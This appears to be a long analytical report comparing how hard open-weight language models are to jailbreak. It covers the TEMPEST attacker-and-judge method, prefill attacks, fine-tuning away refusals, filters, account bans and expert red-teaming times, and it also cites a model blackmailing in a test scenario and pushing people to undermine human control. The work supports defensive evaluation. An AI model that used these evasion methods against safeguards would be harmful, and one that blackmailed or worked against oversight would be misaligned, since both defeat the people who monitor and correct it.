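*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) is one of the few comparisons that measure jailbreak effort across many large open-weight models. The TEMPEST attack runs several conversations at once. An attacker model writes the opening messages, and a judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. The attack drops low-scoring conversations and extends the others, choosing new tactics based on how the target resisted. It stops when a reply scores 10. Young ran it on ten models with the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

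Calls in the table are totals for 100 requests. "All calls" adds the calls to the attacker model and the judge. The last column divides that total by the number of successes, so it includes the effort spent on failures.

| Model | Success rate | Calls to the target | All calls | All calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 115 | 893 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 306 | 1,392 | 14 |
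| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 715 | 2,619 | 26 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1,269 | 4,170 | 43 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2,409 | 7,624 | 77 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 2,804 | 8,658 | 206 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3,318 | 10,325 | 108 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 4,260 | 13,063 | 238 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73% | 7,974 | 24,301 | 333 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 8,038 | 24,456 | 314 |

Young highlights the 27-fold spread in all calls, from 893 for Mistral Large 3 to 24,456. Counting only calls to the target gives a 70-fold spread. The two figures differ because the attacker model writes about six opening messages per request before the target sees any. On Mistral Large 3 the first message usually worked, so most of the 893 calls produced messages that the attack never sent.

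The call counts are most useful for comparing models with nearly equal success rates. Six models have success rates between 96% and 100%, and with 100 requests those differences could easily be due to chance. But among these six, Cogito 2.1 took 29 times as many target calls as Mistral Large 3.

Which model is hardest to jailbreak also depends on whether difficulty is measured by calls or by success rate. Kimi K2 Thinking has the lowest success rate, but both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models took nearly three times as many calls. gpt-oss-120b is hardest when measured by calls per success, with MiniMax M2 third and Kimi K2 Thinking fourth.

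The whole experiment cost about \$2,400, an average of \$2.86 for each of its 839 successes across all ten models. If every call had cost the same, a success would have cost about 22 cents on Mistral Large 3 and \$8 on gpt-oss-120b.

Young also reports the average number of turns to a successful jailbreak, from 1.0 for Mistral Large 3 to 22.7 for MiniMax M2. For nine of the ten models, however, this average equals the number of stored turns divided by all 100 requests, so it includes the failures. MiniMax M2's average also far exceeds the limit of five turns per conversation, so it must add up turns from several conversations. The call counts are a better guide to effort.

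### How well the TEMPEST comparison meets the conditions

The requests, the attack and the attacker model were the same for all ten targets. However, DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was also one of the targets. Language models tend to favour their own output, so its result is the least trustworthy in the table, although its 99% is similar to the results of the models around it.

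To check DeepSeek's judgments, Young used Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, to classify 500 of the conversations. The two models' labels matched on 78.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.537, which is only moderate agreement. DeepSeek labeled 74 conversations harmful that Llama Guard did not, and Llama Guard labeled 32 harmful that DeepSeek did not. Because Llama Guard also makes mistakes, this comparison doesn't give DeepSeek's error rates. The paper also doesn't break the disagreements down by target model.

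DeepSeek's tendency to flag too much as a judge makes models look easier to break, and probably affects the most resistant ones most, although Young argues that it strengthens the findings. An attack stops at the first reply that scores 10, so the judge gave that score to about 78 of the 8,038 responses from gpt-oss-20b, or 1%, and its false-positive rate on that model can't be much higher. But the attack collected 80 responses per request on average. If errors are independent, a 1% false-positive rate would produce at least one false success in 55% of runs of that length. Judge errors could therefore explain much of the model's 78% success rate. They can't explain the result for Mistral Large 3, where the judge flagged about 100 of only 115 responses. The true gap between the easiest and hardest models could therefore be wider than the published one.

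The limit on effort also differed between models in practice. TEMPEST limits the number of conversations and turns, and it abandons conversations that are going badly. Attacks on Kimi K2 Thinking failed on 58 requests but averaged only 28 target calls per request, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b failed on 22 requests and averaged 80 calls. Kimi K2 Thinking's replies probably scored so low that the attack abandoned conversations early. If so, its low call count reflects TEMPEST's rule for abandoning conversations, and an attack that continued them for longer would have used more calls and perhaps succeeded more often.

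Young accessed the models through Ollama's cloud service and acknowledges that some refusals could come from safety layers that a provider added. Anyone who downloaded the same weights would not face those layers.

### Rankings from late 2026

The models in Young's table are a year old, and several organisations have since published comparisons. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, released one for AI agents on 3 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena selected 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet access, and used other models to judge whether the agent had helped.

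On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%. Over five runs, the agents complied at least once with an average of 28.8% of requests, and MiniMax did so with 68.3%. If all requests had been equally hard for MiniMax, it would have complied at least once with 95% of them, so its compliance was concentrated on certain requests.

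Arena meets most of the conditions on the checklist, since it gave every model the same requests, the same number of runs and the same environment. But it did not attack the models, so its ranking compares only direct-request rates, with some repeated sampling, and those rates poorly predict how a model behaves under attack.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures attacks by people competing for prizes. In its November 2026 challenge, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and made 157,308 successful attacks. Among the 24 models it ranks, the success rate per message ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which belongs to Nvidia's family of open-weight models. That is about one success per 333 messages for GPT-6.1 Terra and one per 9 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

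Human attackers can try ideas that no automated attack contains, but it is hard to ensure that they put equal effort into each model. Only 1,179 of the participants jailbroke any model, so how often a model is jailbroken depends partly on who attacked it. People may also give up on a model that is hard to jailbreak, or keep reusing a successful prompt on a weak one. Gray Swan hides the models' names so that participants can't choose targets by reputation, but they can still learn during the contest which models are easy to jailbreak.

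### Filters, combined scores and shared names

Closed models usually run behind their providers' filters, and rankings deal with this in different ways. The index announced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their makers' own interfaces, and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic because an attacker would encounter the models in those forms. It also keeps access equal among open-weight models. However, a gap between an open-weight model and a closed one may come from the model, the filter or both.

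The index also measures more than resistance to attack. It combines four public tests with a new one that applies common adversarial techniques, and models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted double in an ordinary average, a model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 85. Another that refused 90% and answered 60% would score only 80, although it complied with half as many harmful requests. The combined score is useful for somebody choosing a product, since a model that refuses everything is useless, but comparisons of attack effort should use the adversarial test alone.

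Ubicloud, a cloud company, instead excludes from its comparison every prompt that the provider blocked before the model saw it, and reports those prompts separately. This avoids counting the filter's blocks as refusals by the model, but it means that each model is scored on a different set of prompts. If a filter blocks the 80 most obvious of 100 prompts and the model answers 5 of the other 20, the attack's success rate is 25% with blocked prompts excluded and 5% with them included. Neither figure is comparable with the rate for a model that received all 100 prompts.

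Even two results that are both called HarmBench can come from different methods. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to test attacks, and trained a classifier to judge them. Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard sends models 400 HarmBench requests with no attack, so its result is a direct-request rate. It also grades the replies with its own classifier.

### One developer's models under different access

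Results for Moonshot AI's Kimi models show how much a comparison depends on requests and access. The prefill result for Kimi K2 Thinking comes from the test of 23 prefill strategies on 50 models, and *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports two of the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Test | Rate of harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | TEMPEST, user messages only | 97% |
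| Kimi K2 Thinking | TEMPEST, user messages only | 42% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Best single prefill strategy | over 90% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Plain requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Plain requests to an agent, mostly less extreme harms | 8.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | One fixed prefill | up to 99.4% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's compliance rates on plain requests, made without an attack, differ by a factor of 28 between the two tests. Arena included requests for help with fraud, and its 15 agents complied with these in 18.9% of runs, compared with 11.6% for cyberattacks. Arena also let models use tools, and the two tests used different judges. Someone who compares one model's rate from the first test with another's from the second could easily rank the models wrongly.

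Prefill removes most of the differences between models, since an attacker who could try every prefill strategy was able to jailbreak nearly all of the 50 models, whichever family they came from. Kimi K2 Thinking's much greater resistance to TEMPEST than Kimi K2's therefore matters against an attacker who can only send messages, but much less against one who runs the weights and can use prefill. The prefill results give little reason to think that any of these models would take the second attacker much effort to break.

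### Size

Young found almost no relationship between parameter count and jailbreak success rate across ten models, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Ten models are too few to show that size doesn't matter, since the result is compatible with a correlation anywhere between roughly −0.7 and 0.6. Larger models might resist better because they are better at recognising what a disguised request is for, or worse because they can follow more complicated attacks.

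The two gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison because the same company released them together. The larger has nearly six times as many parameters. TEMPEST succeeded on 73% of requests to the larger model and 78% to the smaller, a difference that could easily be chance, and it used almost the same number of calls on each. Attacks succeeded on every request to both Gemma 3, which has 12 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion. Size explains little of the difference between models in Young's table, though it can matter for particular attacks, such as GCG, which succeeded less often on larger Qwen2.5 models.

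### Training and reasoning

Differences in training explain the variation in jailbreak effort better than model size does, although few studies isolate them. Successive versions of Tulu 3 were the same size but took very different amounts of effort to jailbreak. Young's comparison of Kimi K2 with Kimi K2 Thinking also holds architecture and size constant.

Young attributes the fall from 97% to 42% to extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers. Reasoning may well explain part of the fall, but Moonshot gave Kimi K2 Thinking further training and released it as a separate set of weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the extra training. Running the same weights with reasoning switched on and off would separate the two. Counting effort in tokens or FLOPs would also be fairer, because each reply from a reasoning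 model takes much more computation than one from a model that answers directly.

Earlier results conflict on whether reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak. Young cites one comparison in which attacks succeeded slightly less often on DeepSeek-R1 (34.94%) than on its non-reasoning counterpart (39.14%). In another experiment, an attack that imitated a model's own safety reasoning reduced refusals from 98% to below 2%. Young's explanation is that reasoning helps a model recognize harmful requests disguised in ordinary ways, but also gives attackers a new target. TEMPEST doesn't target the reasoning, so reasoning models may look more resistant in this table than they would under an attack that does.

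Arena's results hint at a similar benefit from pausing. Agents that began by calling a tool complied in 26.9% of cases, while those that began with text complied in 2.1%. This doesn't prove that making an agent write first would prevent harm. An agent that has already recognised a request as harmful will often start with a written refusal, so the text may result from the decision to refuse rather than cause it.

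### The gap between attacker and target

When an attacker model writes the prompts, the measured effort depends on its ability as well as the target's. A weak attacker model may fail to disguise the request convincingly, or may lose track of what the original request was. Young cites an experiment in which the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's had a correlation of 0.51 with attack success. In a straight-line fit, the ratio would account for about a quarter of the variation in success, which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained.

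Young's study used DeepSeek V3.1 to attack all ten models, so differences in attacker strength can't explain why some were harder to break than others. The size gap between attacker and target still varied, because the targets differed in size. gpt-oss-20b took the most calls to break, even though its attacker had 32 times as many parameters. It should have been among the easiest if relative size were the main influence.

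Young describes the results as an upper bound on vulnerability because few real attackers would have such a strong attacker model. That may have been reasonable for low-skill attackers in 2025, but it doesn't hold in general, because a better attacker model or method can only raise the best available success rate. Since anyone can keep attacking downloaded weights with newer models, the effort measured for an old open-weight model is likely to fall over time. Rankings could also change, because some targets may have resisted only by being too subtle for the attacker model used at the time. Repeated sampling and prefill don't need an attacker model, so comparisons based on them don't depend on its strength.

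### Whether models have a single order

A ranking implies that models differ along one scale. Statisticians express that assumption in the Rasch model, which a Stanford group has applied to the HELM results for 81 models on 400 requests. In the form suited to safety, the probability that a model responds safely is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's resistance and $z$ is the difficulty of the request. If $\theta - z$ is 0 for one model and 1 for another, they respond safely 50% and 73% of the time. On a request that is harder by 2, the figures fall to 12% and 27%. The gap changes, but the more resistant model stays ahead on every request.

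If attacks worked the same way, with $z$ as the strength of the attack, all attacks would put models in the same order. A very strong attack would push every model close to zero and hide the order without reversing it. The prefill results might fit that description, but the Qwen3-4B results don't, because the safety-trained version resisted PAIR better than the original did but GCG worse. No single value of $\theta$ for each model can produce that reversal, so resistance to rewritten prompts and to gradient search must be at least partly separate.

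How hard the gpt-oss models are to jailbreak also seems to depend heavily on the attack. They needed more calls than any other models under TEMPEST. But in the equal-budget comparison by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM averaged 99.4% success over five targets within 100 calls, so it must have succeeded on at least 97% of requests to each gpt-oss model. The judge there may have been too lenient, but ReNeLLM still beat other attacks on both models under a stricter judge. The large number of calls they needed under TEMPEST is therefore probably specific to that kind of attack.

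### Where the rankings agree

Rankings of models tend to agree when only the list of requests changes, as the HarmBench and JailbreakBench rankings did in the FLOP study by Ehghaghi and colleagues. They agree much less when the attack or the attacker's access to the model changes.

A model's developer is not a reliable predictor of how hard the model is to jailbreak. MiniMax M2 had the second-lowest attack success rate in Young's study, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied most often in Arena's. The two tests differ in almost every item on the checklist, so this doesn't show that MiniMax's models became less safe, but one good result is weak evidence about the company's next release. DeepSeek's results have been more consistent. TEMPEST succeeded on 99% of requests to DeepSeek V3.1, and the attacks that Struppek and colleagues tried on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked almost every time.

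Studies agree most clearly that every open-weight model tested so far can be jailbroken by some attack. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses in all eight open-weight models they attacked with single prompts and longer conversations. They work for Cisco, which has an interest in such findings because it sells AI security products, but researchers with no product to sell have reached the same conclusion.

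## What a model's results say about the security of deployed systems

A system built on a model will take about as much effort to jailbreak as the model did in tests only if four assumptions hold. The testers must attack as well as a real attacker would, and they must test the model in the form in which people will use it. Prompting must be the easiest way to get harmful help, and the defender must do nothing during the attack. In practice, all four assumptions often fail. Some of the failures make a system harder to break than the tested model, and others make it easier.

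### The attacker in the test

The effort measured in a test is only an upper limit on the effort the easiest attack requires, so even a very high figure doesn't guarantee that the model is hard to break. The limit is least informative when a model has added defences and the testers use only attacks designed before those defences existed. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted against a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although the inventors of most had reported rates near zero. They allowed themselves plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all, so their result doesn't measure how much effort is needed to break them.

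The results of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 depended heavily on who attacked it. OpenAI reports in its system card that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the system card by the security company Penligent. FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreaks. It may have faced a stronger system than AISI did, because OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks before release. But FAR.AI's attacks also couldn't adapt to the model's replies, and AISI's experts expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

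Testers can also have advantages that real attackers lack. When AISI looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI's experts unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some of its enforcement during the tests. An outsider without these advantages would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak, but probably no longer to use it once someone had published it.

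### The model tested and the model in use

Testers measure baseline robustness at default settings, but a company that deploys the model usually writes its own system message, adds filters and chooses its own sampling settings. It may also store each weight in fewer bits to save memory.

Any of these changes can affect how much effort a jailbreak takes. At a temperature of zero, for example, an attacker gains almost nothing by sending the same request again. Compression slightly changes the probability of every token, which could change whether the model refuses a borderline request. Anyone who plans to run a compressed copy should therefore test that copy.

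*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the behavior of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, in two deployments. On Moonshot's own service, the model reasoned before answering and a filter was active. The second deployment ran the official weights on the servers of Together, a hosting company, with reasoning switched off and no filter.

| Measure | Moonshot: filter and reasoning | Together: no filter, no reasoning |
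|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty under pressure, from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

Because the filter and the reasoning changed together, either could explain most of these differences, but the filter probably caused the refusals of harmless prompts. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On Moonshot's service, most of the harmless prompts got an empty reply, as did 93.1% of the questions from a biology test. A model that refuses normally writes a refusal, so the empty replies suggest that a filter stopped the exchange. Without the filter, the model refused only 4% of the harmless prompts.

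The filter may not have been good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it blocked 69% of all prompts regardless of content, the refusal rate on harmless prompts would rise from 4% to 70%, as it did in the audit. The share of unsafe prompts answered would fall from 13.5% to 4.2%, compared with the 2% that Agarwal measured. Indiscriminate blocking could therefore explain most of the apparent gain in safety, with reasoning perhaps contributing to the rest. The exact figures are uncertain because the audit's appendix lists refusal rates of 44.2% for unsafe prompts and 98% for safe ones, which match neither deployment.

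The drop in blackmail is harder to attribute. Reasoning is the likelier explanation, although a filter that emptied four fifths of the replies could also have produced the whole drop. Agarwal read 100 episodes, apparently from Moonshot's service, and in every one he found an explicit statement by the model that the scenario was a test, so the filter can't have removed all the text from those episodes. But recognising the test wasn't enough to prevent blackmail. With reasoning off, the model still recognised the test in 91% of episodes, and it chose blackmail in about a quarter. Running the Together copy with reasoning on would separate the effect of reasoning from that of the filter.

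Filters can also distort measurements of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Agarwal tested for comparison, scored 26.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Its provider had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and the model scored 65.1% on the rest. Users of the service would get the lower level of performance, but an attacker who bypassed the filter would get something closer to the higher one.

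Agarwal also reports each model's StrongREJECT score as a measure of jailbreak robustness, where lower is safer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score of the four models, at 0.032, and Kimi K3 scored 0.048. But the 313 prompts appear to be the plain harmful requests that come with StrongREJECT, so the scores would be closer to a measure of how the models respond to direct requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low score does not mean it is hard to jailbreak, since FAR.AI broke it in 15 minutes with a public jailbreak.

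### Removing refusals through the weights

A person who has a model's weights can train it a little further so that it stops refusing, instead of searching for a prompt that gets past its refusals. They can then ask for what they want in plain words.

OpenAI tested how an attacker could modify its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note that developers usually estimate the risk of an open release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. These tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker can change. The researchers therefore trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on general benchmarks.

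In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further on biology, it scored above the human experts. Some of that gain came from the extra biology training, but the original score of zero didn't mean that the model lacked the knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computation. The budget was meant for trying to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which is much harder than removing refusals. They note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. By May 2026, removing the guardrails had become far easier and more popular over a few months, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026),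 a report by the American public radio station WYSU.

The price of a jailbreak is therefore only one of the prices available to this attacker. If a harmful answer costs $j$ with a jailbreak and $r$ from a model that no longer refuses, and an altered copy costs $F$ to make or obtain, then the cheapest way to get $n$ answers costs

$$\min\left(nj,\; F + nr\right)$$

In the TEMPEST experiment, a successful jailbreak of gpt-oss-120b cost roughly \$8. If altering the model cost a hypothetical \$500 and each answer from the altered copy cost almost nothing, the altered copy would be cheaper overall from the 63rd answer onwards. If somebody else has already published an altered copy, the only fixed cost is the download, and the altered copy is probably cheaper from the first answer. The model's strong resistance to TEMPEST would hardly slow down an attacker who used an altered copy.

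For this reason, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends that risk assessments of open-weight models cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify them. Once an attacker has removed a model's refusals, the harm they can do depends on what the model knows and can do. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because, even after the hostile training, it performed worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, and on most biology tests some other open-weight model already did about as well.

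### Defenders who can respond

In most jailbreak experiments, the target never reacts to the attack, however many harmful requests it receives, but the operator of a hosted service can. *GPT-5.6*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of protections for that model, which includes checks while the model is writing, signals about the user's account, different levels of access for different users, monitoring and enforcement. OpenAI also keeps searching for jailbreaks after release, and when somebody reports one, it reproduces the attack, blocks it and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also trained the model to adjust its behaviour towards users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

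A simple model shows what banning accounts adds to the cost of an attack. Suppose that each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. After each failed attempt, the operator bans the account with probability $d$, and the attacker has to pay $A$ for a new one. An account ends in either a success or a ban, and the chance that it ends in a success is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

The attacker goes through the inverse of this number of accounts on average, so the expected cost of the first success is

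$$\frac{c}{p} + A\,\frac{p + (1-p)d}{p}$$

Take attempts that cost 1 cent, accounts that cost \$20 and a 5% chance of a ban after each failure.

| Chance of success per attempt | Own computer, no account | Hosted, no bans | Hosted, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | \$1.00 | \$21.00 | \$120.00 |
| 50% | \$0.02 | \$20.02 | \$21.02 |

Bans make the resistant model almost six times as expensive to break, but add only 5% to the cost of breaking the weak one, because an attacker usually succeeds on the weak model before the operator notices. Monitoring works best on a model that is already hard to jailbreak. In the example, each account on the resistant model lasts about 17 attempts, which gives the operator time to detect the attack.

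The model assumes that the attacker does all the experimenting on the service. If the service runs on open weights, an attacker can instead experiment on a private copy and contact the service only with a prompt that already works. Attackers can sometimes avoid experimenting on the service even when it runs on a closed model, because some attacks developed on one model also work on another.

An operator can also repair a weakness, but only in the copies it controls. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still do all of these things, but only for its own customers.

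### One model on a company's server and on an attacker's computer

A furniture retailer might use gpt-oss-120b for its customer-service chat while an attacker runs the same model at home. TEMPEST sent this model 7,974 messages and succeeded 73 times, or about 109 messages per success, counting the messages in failed attempts.

The retailer's customers control only their own messages, as the attacker did in the experiment, so 109 messages is a reasonable first estimate of how many that attack would need to jailbreak the model itself. The retailer's own system message could make the true number higher or lower. The estimate could also be far too high if an attacker knows a better method. In a different experiment, ReNeLLM succeeded on nearly every request to the same model within 100 calls.

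The retailer can use the figure to decide how good its filter has to be. Suppose it wants no more than one harmful answer per 10,000 hostile messages. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the filter can miss about one in 92 of gpt-oss-120b's harmful answers and still meet that target. In the same experiment, 100 successful attacks on Mistral Large 3 took 115 messages, so with that model the filter could miss only one harmful answer in 8,700. Few companies could be confident of a filter that good, and the difference is a strong reason to choose gpt-oss-120b.

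But the filter's mistakes may well be related to the model's. If the filter never catches an attack, as happened with PAIR and the filter in front of Vicuna, jailbreaking the retailer's system would still take 109 messages. To find out the actual number, the retailer has to attack the finished system, with its own system message and filter in place.

The retailer should also test the requests it has reason to worry about. HarmBench and JailbreakBench mostly contain requests for help with crimes, abuse and weapons. The retailer may be more concerned that its assistant will promise refunds it can't give or reveal another customer's address, and resistance to a question about explosives is poor evidence that the assistant won't do either.

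For someone running the model at home, 109 messages is an upper limit that hardly matters. They face no filter, have no account to lose, and can begin any answer and have the model continue it. If they use a copy altered so that it no longer refuses, they don't need a jailbreak. If a better-trained version of the model raised the figure to 1,000 messages, the retailer would gain a lot, but the person at home could keep using an altered copy with no extra effort. That person is limited by the model's abilities and the hardware they can afford.

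### How long experts take to break deployed systems

The most direct evidence about the security of deployed systems comes from attacking them with all their safeguards in place. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time that expert red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted only if it extracted forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. AISI's experts found one in every system they tested.

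The times varied greatly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the AISI team, gives approximate figures for several comparisons.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked on biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Two kinds of request to the same system: other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
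| Recent systems from two providers, both attacked on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The 40-fold increase is real progress, though it partly compares two kinds of work. Finding and applying an attack that was already public took 10 minutes, while developing a new one took 7 hours. AISI also based this comparison on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

A single figure for a system can mislead, because resistance to jailbreaks varies with the kind of request. The system that took 5 hours to jailbreak on biology took 10 minutes on other subjects. According to AISI, this is because companies add some safeguards, such as separate monitoring models, for only one kind of misuse, and because subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Even within one subject, AISI's experts found some harmful requests that a system answered without any jailbreak.

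AISI measured much shorter attack times for open-weight models than for well-defended closed systems, and similar times to closed systems or subject areas with weaker defences. The written summary of Davies' talk gives the difference as a factor of 15, but that number isn't in the transcript. The times come from a few experts attacking a few systems. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the 7-hour one.

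AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to jailbreaks. It compared their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan. In a straight-line fit, capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies describes the trend as positive but small, and credits the large improvements to companies that invested in defences.

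A more capable model can help the attacker. If it can read a rare language or an encoding that the monitoring model in front of it can't, the attacker can use that language or encoding to hold a conversation the monitor can't read. Upgrading the model but keeping the old filter may therefore make the system easier to break. A weak correlation across models doesn't show how often this happens, but it does mean a good capability score is a poor reason to skip the security test.

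### Requests that need no jailbreak

Sometimes a model does not refuse a harmful request, so jailbreaking it takes effectively no effort. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network (CAISI, 2026).

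The model's abilities limited it much more than its safeguards did. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over the simulated network, and it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. It scored 32% on a test of exploit development but did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps and reached that outcome on about 20 tasks.

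Those American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures what the models can do. Members of the public would have more trouble getting the same help. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the same warning about more recent results. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to an attacker who can't get past a stronger model's safeguards.

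AISI had a similar experience with other open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task but completed it after AISI repeated the task a few times. FAR.AI, however, found that the same model refused every plain request for help with weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. The results probably differ because the two groups made different kinds of requests. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test system looks like ordinary security work, and a model trained to refuse it would also refuse many legitimate users.

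Measurements of jailbreaking effort are of limited use for judging the risk of cyberattacks. A standard list of test requests contains obviously harmful ones, because its makers need requests that models will refuse. An attacker can often break a cyberattack into technical tasks that don't look harmful, and then the main expense is running the model. AISI estimates that a long attempt to attack a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost \$1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and \$46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about \$85 for two closed Claude models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed.

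### What baseline figures are good for

Baseline figures are still worth collecting because they can expose a weak model cheaply. One reliable attack is enough to prove that a model is easy to break, although even thousands of failed attempts don't prove that it is secure. If a public jailbreak works within 15 minutes, a company doesn't need to pay for weeks of expert testing to know that it can't rely on the model's own refusals.

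Baseline figures also help to locate a weakness. If testers attack a model on its own and then again behind its filter, the difference between the two results measures how much protection the filter adds against those attacks. Without the first result, a company wouldn't know how much protection would remain if somebody bypassed the filter.

Test results are also useful for comparing versions of one model. A test may miss the easiest attack on both versions, and its judge may be too strict on both, but if these errors stay about the same, the results can still indicate which version is harder to jailbreak. OpenAI relies partly on offline tests of this kind, along with expert attacks, to conclude that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

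In a small test, however, a difference due to chance can look like progress. If an attack succeeds on about half of 100 requests to each version, and the two results are independent, the success rates have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 400 requests per version, a difference of about 7 points is enough. Giving both versions the same requests and comparing the results for each request usually makes the test more sensitive.

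A developer may also train the new version on the attacks in the test, which lowers the success rate even if the model is no harder to break in other ways. Testers can guard against this by keeping some attacks secret from the people who train the model, and by having someone design new attacks against each version.
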